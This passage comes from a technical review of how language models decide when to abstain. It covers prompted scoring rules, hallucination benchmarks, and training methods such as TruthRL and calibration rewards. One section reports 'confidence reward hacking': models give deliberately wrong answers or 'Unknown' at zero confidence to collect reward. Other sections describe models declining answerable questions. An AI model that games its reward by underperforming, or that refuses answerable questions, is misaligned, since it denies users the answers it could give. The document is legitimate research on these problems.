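| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 19 | 63 | 66 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17 | 14 | 38 | 41 |

Even with no scoring rule, the added line raised average abstention from 4% to 54%. The threshold had almost no effect. Without the line, the 12 versions abstained slightly less when abstaining was worth more.

Abstention rates of 93% leave little room for a further rise, but that can't fully explain the result, because Phi-4's rate had plenty of room to rise and barely changed. The models may also have assigned nearly every answer a probability below 0.5, so that abstaining at every threshold would follow the rule. If so, their estimates were much too low, because when an outside cut-off was applied to recalibrated P(True) at t = 0.5, 46% of the same questions were answered, and 71% of those answers were correct.

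A model that compares a fixed confidence with t can't decline a question at one threshold and then answer the same question at a higher one. With the rule alone, the 12 versions made such reversals on 13.5% of questions on average, and one did so on 40%. Moon notes that the stated threshold might change a model's confidence, in which case a model could make a reversal while still following the rule.

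Moon tested whether the models failed because they didn't know their own chance of being right by giving them a probability. The prompt showed a model its own answer, the probability that it was correct and the scoring rule, then asked whether to submit the answer or abstain. On a measure where 1 means a sharp switch at the stated threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Some of them appeared to mix the supplied probability with their own judgment of the answer, so the test doesn't perfectly isolate their ability to compare the probability with the threshold. Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 did better, at 0.46 and 0.31, but in the ordinary task the threshold still had little effect on how often they abstained.

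These results are compatible with models using some form of confidence. With the added line, the 12 versions answered only 7–9% of the questions but got 81–84% of those right, compared with 35–61% when forced to answer everything. Their choice of questions was therefore far from random, and Moon found no clear advantage in choosing by P(True) at the same coverage. The models seem able to pick out the answers that are more likely to be right, but they seem not to follow the instruction about how likely that must be.

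More capable models follow the rule somewhat better. According to Moon, the four frontier models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold t rose. But at 0.75 and 0.9, they still scored lower than a model that never answers.

### Paying a model to abstain

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, tried to improve existing models' decisions by changing only the prompt. They asked the model for an answer and a confidence, told it the points for each outcome, and listed five principles, such as making no assumptions without evidence. In the main version, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 and abstaining earns 0.4. Whenever a model abstained, they then made it give its best guess, which showed whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

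On PopQA, the results for three models were:

| Model | Prompt | Questions answered | Errors among the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Question only | 97% | 53.3% |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29.0% | 22.0% |
| | I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Question only | 99.9% | 44.4% |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 70.4% | 32.5% |
| | I-CALM | 70.6% | 32.2% |
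| Llama 3 8B | Question only | 96.3% | 68.3% |
| | Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| | I-CALM | 44.7% | 51.5% |

Given the same permission to say "I don't know", Llama declined almost every question and Gemini declined less than a third, so as in Moon's experiment, wording alone can largely determine how often a model declines. Under I-CALM's scoring, answering is the better choice only when confidence is above 0.7. A well-calibrated model that answered only above this threshold would be wrong on less than 30% of the questions it answered. None of the three models had an error rate that low, though Gemini came close.

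Asking GPT-5 mini to state its confidence helped it choose when to answer. When Zong and colleagues removed this request, the model answered only 25% of the questions and withheld many more of its right answers. But GPT-5 mini did not simply apply a cut-off to its stated confidence. An outside rule that kept the answers with the highest stated confidence, at the same coverage, would have had an error rate of 32.3%, slightly better than the model's own 35.5%. For Llama, the rule would have done worse than the model, with an error rate of 57.1% against 51.5%, so Llama's decisions drew on some information about correctness that its stated confidence left out.

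Zong and colleagues also presented GPT-5 mini with extreme payoffs. When abstaining earns a reward, the confidence cut-off for answering is the sum of the penalty for a wrong answer and that reward, divided by the sum of the penalty and the points for a correct answer.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | Answering pays above | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | 48.1% | 90.0% |
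| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 0.01 | 40.0% | 94.2% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 0.99 | 47.4% | 90.6% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never | 77.6% | 67.7% |

Multiplying the penalty for errors by 100 changed almost nothing, although it should have made the model decline nearly every question. Raising the reward for abstaining made the model abstain much more often, but still far less than it should have. When abstaining earned 40 points and a correct answer earned 1, the rational choice was always to abstain, yet GPT-5 mini gave two thirds of its correct answers instead of abstaining.

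This seems to conflict with Moon's results, where raising t, which is also a reward for abstaining, had no effect. But t rose only from 0.5 to 0.9, while Zong and colleagues multiplied their reward by 100. Moon suggests that whether a prompt rewards abstaining at all matters more than the size of the reward. That would fit both experiments reasonably well, and would mean that the numbers in a prompt serve more to signal that abstaining is encouraged than as values the model uses in a calculation.

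### Frontier models in late 2026

Benchmarks that penalise errors show how the strongest models split questions between answering and abstaining. On AA-Omniscience, one such benchmark, only four of 40 models gave more right answers than wrong ones when it appeared in November 2025, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong.

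Scores are now much higher. Artificial Analysis's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 led on it in December 2026 with 79% correct and a net score of 67, so it answered about 12% wrongly and declined or only partly answered the other 9%.

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon abstains much more. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions a model did not answer correctly. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that Carbon had the lowest rate among models with at least 45% correct. Since no model's net score exceeds 67, Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 69%. These two limits on accuracy give the ranges in the table. The Claude Mythos Preview figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a web version of part of Anthropic's system card, and concern 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's internal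 set of difficult questions.

| Model | Test and date | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partial | Correct among right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100Q-Hard, spring 2026 | 60.1% | 27.0% | 12.9% | 69% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | AA-Omniscience v1.1, November 2026 | 45–69% | 1–2% | 30–53% | At least 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | AA-Omniscience v1.1, December 2026 | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 87% |

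Carbon must be more likely to decline when it doesn't know the answer. If its refusals were unrelated to whether it knew the answer, it would also have been right on about 95% of the questions it declined, which is implausible on a test where the best accuracy is 79%. We can't tell from these figures whether Carbon declines because it has low confidence in a particular fact or because it recognises obscure subjects.

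Fable scores higher than Carbon under the benchmark's penalty of one point per error. With a penalty of nine points, which corresponds to a confidence cut-off of 0.9, Fable would score about −29 and Carbon at least 24. Fable might abstain more if the prompt stated the larger penalty, but the experiments with stated penalties give little reason to expect this.

A model can achieve a low hallucination rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so a low rate alone does not show that a model is good. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, at 8%. The rate also does not necessarily fall as models improve. *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) lists rates from June 2026 on the earlier version of the test: 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 86% for GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 28% for GLM-5.2. Anthropic reports in its September 2026 system card for Claude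 Mythos 5.1 that the model abstains less often on closed-book questions than its predecessor, Mythos 5. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

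## How further training changes confidence and abstention

A prompt can make a model decline more often, but it gives only loose control over which questions the model declines. Training could give firmer control because it changes the weights, but ordinary post-training often makes the model's confidence less reliable.

### Confidence before and after post-training

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is usually cited for this loss of calibration. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, cite it as evidence that standard reinforcement learning erodes calibration. Kadavath and colleagues had already seen the problem in post-trained models in 2022, and largely corrected it with a single temperature of 2.5. They were not surprised, because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. They warned that more intensive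 training might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

Later methods of restoring calibration were more complex. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted a separate temperature for each token, which improved calibration by 10% to 50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) studied models after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. In one test, the calibration error was 0.195 after DPO, 0.113 after temperature scaling and 0.024 after further fine-tuning designed to restore calibration. When the researchers trained on calibration error alone, the error fell almost to zero, but the model guessed at random and got 25% of answers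 right.

The damage to calibration depends on the kind of post-training. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Only the DPO version was significantly miscalibrated. Their explanation is that supervised fine-tuning, like pre-training, rewards probabilities that match the data, while DPO does not.

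*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning of Qwen3-4B on identical training data. Supervised fine-tuning gave an ECE of 0.034 and an AUROC of 0.879, while reinforcement learning gave an AUROC of 0.809. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so supervised fine-tuning seems able to restore lost calibration.

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, found a more complicated pattern in models that reason before they answer. They trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning trained the first to imitate a stronger model's correct solutions, reinforcement learning rewarded the second for correct final answers, and distillation trained the third on solutions it wrote itself, using the stronger model's probabilities for each token as targets.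 They measured confidence by how sharply peaked each model's token probabilities were.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

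The AUROC column measures how well the model's confidence before it writes anything predicts whether most of its solutions will reach the right answer. After reinforcement learning, this confidence was worse than chance. The model tended to be most confident on the problems it would fail, so reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680. Its confidence became useful once it had finished its solutions, when keeping only the most confident tenth raised accuracy by 5.4 points. By contrast, the distilled model's early confidence was the most informative, but later in its reasoning it became more confident in wrong solutions than in right ones.

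These results come from one small model that had already been post-trained, and the task, recalling birthplaces, involves no long chain of reasoning. But they show that a readout can stop working or reverse after further training.

### Relabelling the questions a model gets wrong

The simplest way to teach abstention is supervised fine-tuning. In *R-Tuning*, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) had a model answer every question in a training set, then split the questions by whether its answer matched the reference. In their main version, the fine-tuning data kept the correct answer to every question and added "I am sure" if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. A variant replaced the answers to the questions the model had got wrong with an expression of uncertainty. This variant addresses Schulman's worry about fine-tuning on facts a model lacks, because it doesn't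 train the model to state them.

To test whether this skill carries over to new subjects, they trained three models on half of the subject areas in two question sets and tested them on the other half. They scored the models by average precision, which is higher when correct answers get more confidence than wrong ones, but also rises with accuracy. On unseen subjects, R-Tuning beat ordinary fine-tuning in four of the six comparisons, and its scores ranged from 3.5 points lower to 13.2 points higher.

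Labels based on a single attempt put many half-known facts in the wrong group, since a model's answer can change with the prompt. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, built a more careful version to compare with their own method. They sampled 256 answers per question and relabelled the question "I don't know" only if every answer was wrong. This rule is very lenient towards guessing, because a question that the model gets right 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one correct answer in 256, and so of counting as known.

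### Why a reward for correctness favours guessing

Reinforcement learning doesn't need labels for which facts a model knows, but its effect depends on the reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. A model with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average by answering and 0 by declining. This reward therefore favors answering whenever the chance of being right is above zero, just as accuracy-only benchmarks reward guessing. The model's stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so it earns the same 0.05 on average whether it reports 5% or 99%.

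Wei, Yang and colleagues give a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Their training method samples a group of responses to each question and compares each response's reward with the group's average. Responses that score above the average become more likely, and those that score below it become less likely.

Suppose a group of eight contains one right answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions. The average reward is (1 − 5)/8 = −0.5, so the abstentions, at 0, are above average and become more likely. With five right answers and one wrong one, the average is +0.5 and the abstentions become less likely. In general, an abstention beats the average by

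(wrong answers − right answers) / group size

With a penalty of one point for wrong answers, training therefore pushes the model to decline questions when its chance of being right is below the cut-off of 0.5. If abstentions also earn −1, they score below the group average whenever the group contains a right answer. In the experiments, the model soon stopped abstaining under this two-way reward.

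The researchers trained on CRAG and tested on CRAG and three other question sets. The table shows the closed-book results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over all four sets. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

| Training | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original chat model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Ordinary supervised fine-tuning | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
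| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Two-way reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Three-way reward (TruthRL) | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

TruthRL gave 5.7 percentage points fewer correct answers than the version trained with the two-way reward, and 42.8 points fewer wrong ones. If both versions have the same factual knowledge, about 12% of the questions that TruthRL declined would have received a correct answer from the other version. On Natural Questions, a set of Google searches not used in its training, TruthRL gave almost as many correct answers as the original model (43.8% against 43.9%), while wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9%.

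R-Tuning looks much worse, since it declined almost half of the questions and was no more accurate on the rest than the original model. Most of its lost correct answers seem to come from the fine-tuning rather than the refusals. Ordinary fine-tuning alone cut correct answers from 32.1% to 24.8%, and refusing lowered them by a further 4.9 points.

### How much abstention to reward

Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. If a right answer earns +1, a wrong answer −1 and abstaining r, then answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being right is above (1 + r)/2. These results are for CRAG, with retrieved documents in the prompt.

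| Reward for abstaining | Answering pays above | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 0.50 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Each increase in the reward for abstaining made the model decline more often, as it should. The researchers conclude that a reward of 0 is best, but they judge all three versions by a score that also gives 0 for abstaining. If an abstention is worth half a point to the user, the third version scores highest, with 51.6 points per hundred questions against 49.2. Developers should therefore train with the values that their users will face. A service can't do this with one fixed reward if errors harm some of its users more than others.

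A fixed reward also treats all abstentions alike, even though the model would usually have answered some of the questions correctly. In *CalibraRL*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3 8B questions with documents and collected the questions to which it replied "I don't know". They then sampled more responses to these questions and measured accuracy among the responses that gave an answer. Accuracy was low for many questions, but above one half for some and close to 1 for others.

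To fix this, they set the reward for abstaining separately for each question, using the other responses in its group. They start by treating every accuracy from 0 to 1 as equally likely, update on the right and wrong answers, and compute the probability Q that the model's accuracy on the question is below one half. Abstaining then earns 0.5 × (2Q − 1). This reward is about +0.39 when one answer is right and four are wrong (Q = 57/64), and about −0.39 when four are right and one is wrong. Together with a penalty for confident errors, this method reduced average ECE by 30.8% across two models and three datasets.

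Using the model's current answers matters because its abilities change during training. Wei, Yang and colleagues gave a bonus for abstaining on questions that the model had failed in all 256 samples before training. The average score, again with retrieved documents, fell from 25.6 to 23.2. They attribute the drop to labels that no longer matched what the model could answer.

### Rewarding an honest probability

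A reward can also apply to the confidence itself. Damani and colleagues ask the model for an answer and a confidence q, and pay

reward = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The first term rewards correctness, and the second subtracts the Brier score for that answer. If the answer is correct with probability p, the average reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

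The confidence q appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and lowers the expected reward otherwise. Reporting the true probability is therefore optimal. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. With p = 0.3, the expected reward is 0.09 for reporting 0.3 and −0.27 for reporting 0.9. Under a reward for correctness alone, it would be 0.3 in both cases.

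Without the correctness term, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct has an expected reward of −p(1 − p), which is negative for any uncertain answer. The model can get a reward of 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting a confidence of 0. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. It can also happen if the Brier term is too large. Doubling that term changes the honest model's expected reward to p(2p − 1), so a deliberately wrong answer gets a higher reward whenever p is below 0.5.

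They tested this by training Qwen 2.5 3B on questions that came with source texts, after removing two of the texts at random. A question is harder if the missing texts were relevant. The figures are accuracies:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
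| Minus Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With the doubled term, the model lost about 16% of its correct answers to easy questions and 54% of those to hard ones. Models trained on such rewards sometimes replied "Unknown" with a confidence of 0, even to questions they could sometimes answer, because trying to answer did not raise their expected reward. Doubling the term did little harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy almost to zero on another.

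Tan, Lin and colleagues also connect these rewards to the exams with stated penalties that Kalai and colleagues propose. Suppose an examiner picks a threshold t at random, with density 2(1 − t), and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. The model sits the exam only if its stated confidence c is above t. A right answer then earns, on average,

∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) dt = 1 − (1 − c)²

and a wrong one loses

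∫₀ᶜ 2(1 − t) · t/(1 − t) dt = c²

Damani and colleagues' reward gives exactly these values. Training on it is like training on a set of exams, one for each possible penalty for a wrong answer, where the model's stated confidence determines which exams it takes.

### What the calibration reward achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on a similar set of questions, a version of HotpotQA with some of the relevant paragraphs missing. They then tested it on six other sets, including TriviaQA and SimpleQA, without further training.

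| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

After training on correctness alone, the model's accuracy and ECE add up to 1 on both kinds of test. It must therefore have reported nearly 100% confidence in almost every answer, which also explains its AUROC of 0.50. Most of this overconfidence was present before reinforcement learning, since the base model's accuracy and ECE already add up to about 0.93.

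The calibration reward nearly eliminated calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On the other sets, the ECE was still large, at 0.21, and the model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. Its improved AUROC on those sets is more encouraging, because recalibration on a graded sample could correct the confidence values. Prompting the model to reason about its uncertainty explained little of the gain. Without that step, the model trained with the calibration reward had an ECE of 0.09 on HotpotQA. Adding the step to the model trained only on correctness lowered the ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

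*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports less success with this kind of reward in several attempts on Qwen3-14B with TriviaQA. In the longest run, average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 through 437 training steps, although accuracy ranged from 0.69 to 0.81. Supervised training on confidences from a probe brought the ECE down to 0.031. The researchers had tuned the reinforcement learning only lightly. The method may also have struggled because it learns from differences within a group of responses. If a model nearly always states about 92%, it rarely produces the lower number that the reward would favour.

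### Training the model or selecting its answers

Terven and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with the trained selector that judges a fixed model's answers. They trained Qwen3-14B to answer or write "IDK" under stated confidence thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and tested it at 0.65 and 0.85. Four versions of the training differed in how they grouped responses, how they assigned thresholds to questions, and whether the reward depended on the stated threshold. The results on TriviaQA, averaged over both test thresholds, were:

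| Method | Questions answered | Errors among the answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 |
| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 |
| Recalibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

Reinforcement learning greatly improved on the prompt alone, but its best version scored slightly below recalibrated P(True). Results varied so much across the three training runs of each version that comparisons between versions were inconclusive. Training all 12 runs took 23.7 hours, compared with 1.9 hours for three selectors. The budgets and data were not matched, so these results do not show that selection is better in general. On NQ-Open, neither approach beat a model that never answers.

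The trained models had also hardly learned to use the threshold. Raising it from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered the share of questions answered by 2.0 percentage points when the training reward had depended on the threshold, and by 2.2 points when it had not. Terven and colleagues identify one obstacle to learning the threshold. Under their scoring rule, if every response in a group is an answer, a larger penalty lowers all the rewards equally, so each reward's difference from the group average stays the same. The model can therefore learn what the threshold means only from groups that mix answers and abstentions. A selector avoids this problem because its operator can move the cut-off without retraining.

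*DeclineCraft* (2026) raises a similar doubt about models fine-tuned to abstain, in tests where they could use both retrieved documents and their own knowledge. Training made the models decline more of the questions they should decline, but also attempt fewer of the answerable ones. Abstain-R1 3B, one of these models, correctly declined 87.7% of the questions it should have declined and attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly declined just as often but attempted 78.7% of the answerable questions. Abstain-R1 came close to Gemini with only 3 billion parameters, but its training had mostly traded coverage for caution.

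### Consulting knowledge or recognising kinds of question

As Goldberg warned, a model may learn to refuse whole types of questions, so training could reduce errors without teaching the model to consult its knowledge of each fact.

Some trained models rely on cues of this kind. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about a robot's surroundings. After supervised fine-tuning, their abstentions depended heavily on words such as "who" and "design". They gave identical responses to the same question in different scenes, even though only some of the scenes contained the answer. A closed-book model with the same fault would decline questions based on their wording, regardless of what it knows about the subject.

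The cue can also be in the instructions. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers removed this instruction from all the test prompts, the model failed on every unanswerable question. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) describes the reverse error, in which a model that could answer picks "Unknown" because the prompt offers it. It traces this partly to preference data that reward abstaining whether or not the model can answer.

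Refusal training also transfers poorly between kinds of error. Cheang and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions that led to associated errors, but it refused only 23.5% of questions that led to unassociated errors, which are normally easier to detect.

TruthRL's results on Natural Questions are the best evidence here that training can teach something more general. Wrong answers fell sharply on this new set of questions, while correct answers hardly changed. A rule based on the wording of questions would be unlikely to carry over so well, but one based on how familiar the subject is might. Only comparing equally well-known subjects could rule out that explanation.

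Later training can undo what a model has learned about declining questions. *SEAT* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B originally distinguished common facts from questions about invented people and documents, and declined the latter. After ordinary fine-tuning on new facts, it confidently answered questions about other unknown things that it had previously declined. The paper proposes updating only a small share of the weights, to limit how far training shifts the hidden states that underlie the old behaviour.

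### Reasoning training and abstention

Training models to reason often rewards only a correct final answer, so it might encourage guessing. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AbstentionBench* with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some rest on a false premise, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The main measure is the share of these questions on which a model abstains, and pointing out the problem counts as abstaining.

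Two models trained to reason abstained 24% less on average than the chat models they were made from. They abstained less even on mathematics and science questions, where reasoning training had raised accuracy. In the Tülu 3 series of models, supervised fine-tuning and DPO mostly increased abstention, but reduced it on questions with missing context. The final stage of post-training, reinforcement learning with rewards for verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. DPO thus seems to help a model abstain while harming its calibration.

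Letting one of the reasoning models reason at greater length raised its accuracy but left abstention unchanged or made it worse. The model often expressed doubt in its written reasoning or noted that something was missing, then invented the missing detail and gave a definite answer. A system prompt describing when to abstain improved abstention in both reasoning and ordinary models.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and the test bears only indirectly on closed-book questions, because a missing weight can be spotted from the question itself, but a question about an obscure award doesn't show whether the model has learned who won it. The loss also doesn't seem to be inevitable with reasoning. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models on about 60% unanswerable and 40% answerable questions and rewarded them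 for stopping once they noticed that information was missing. The trained models abstained more often on unanswerable questions, and in one comparison their reasoning on those questions shrank from 1,261 tokens to 591.
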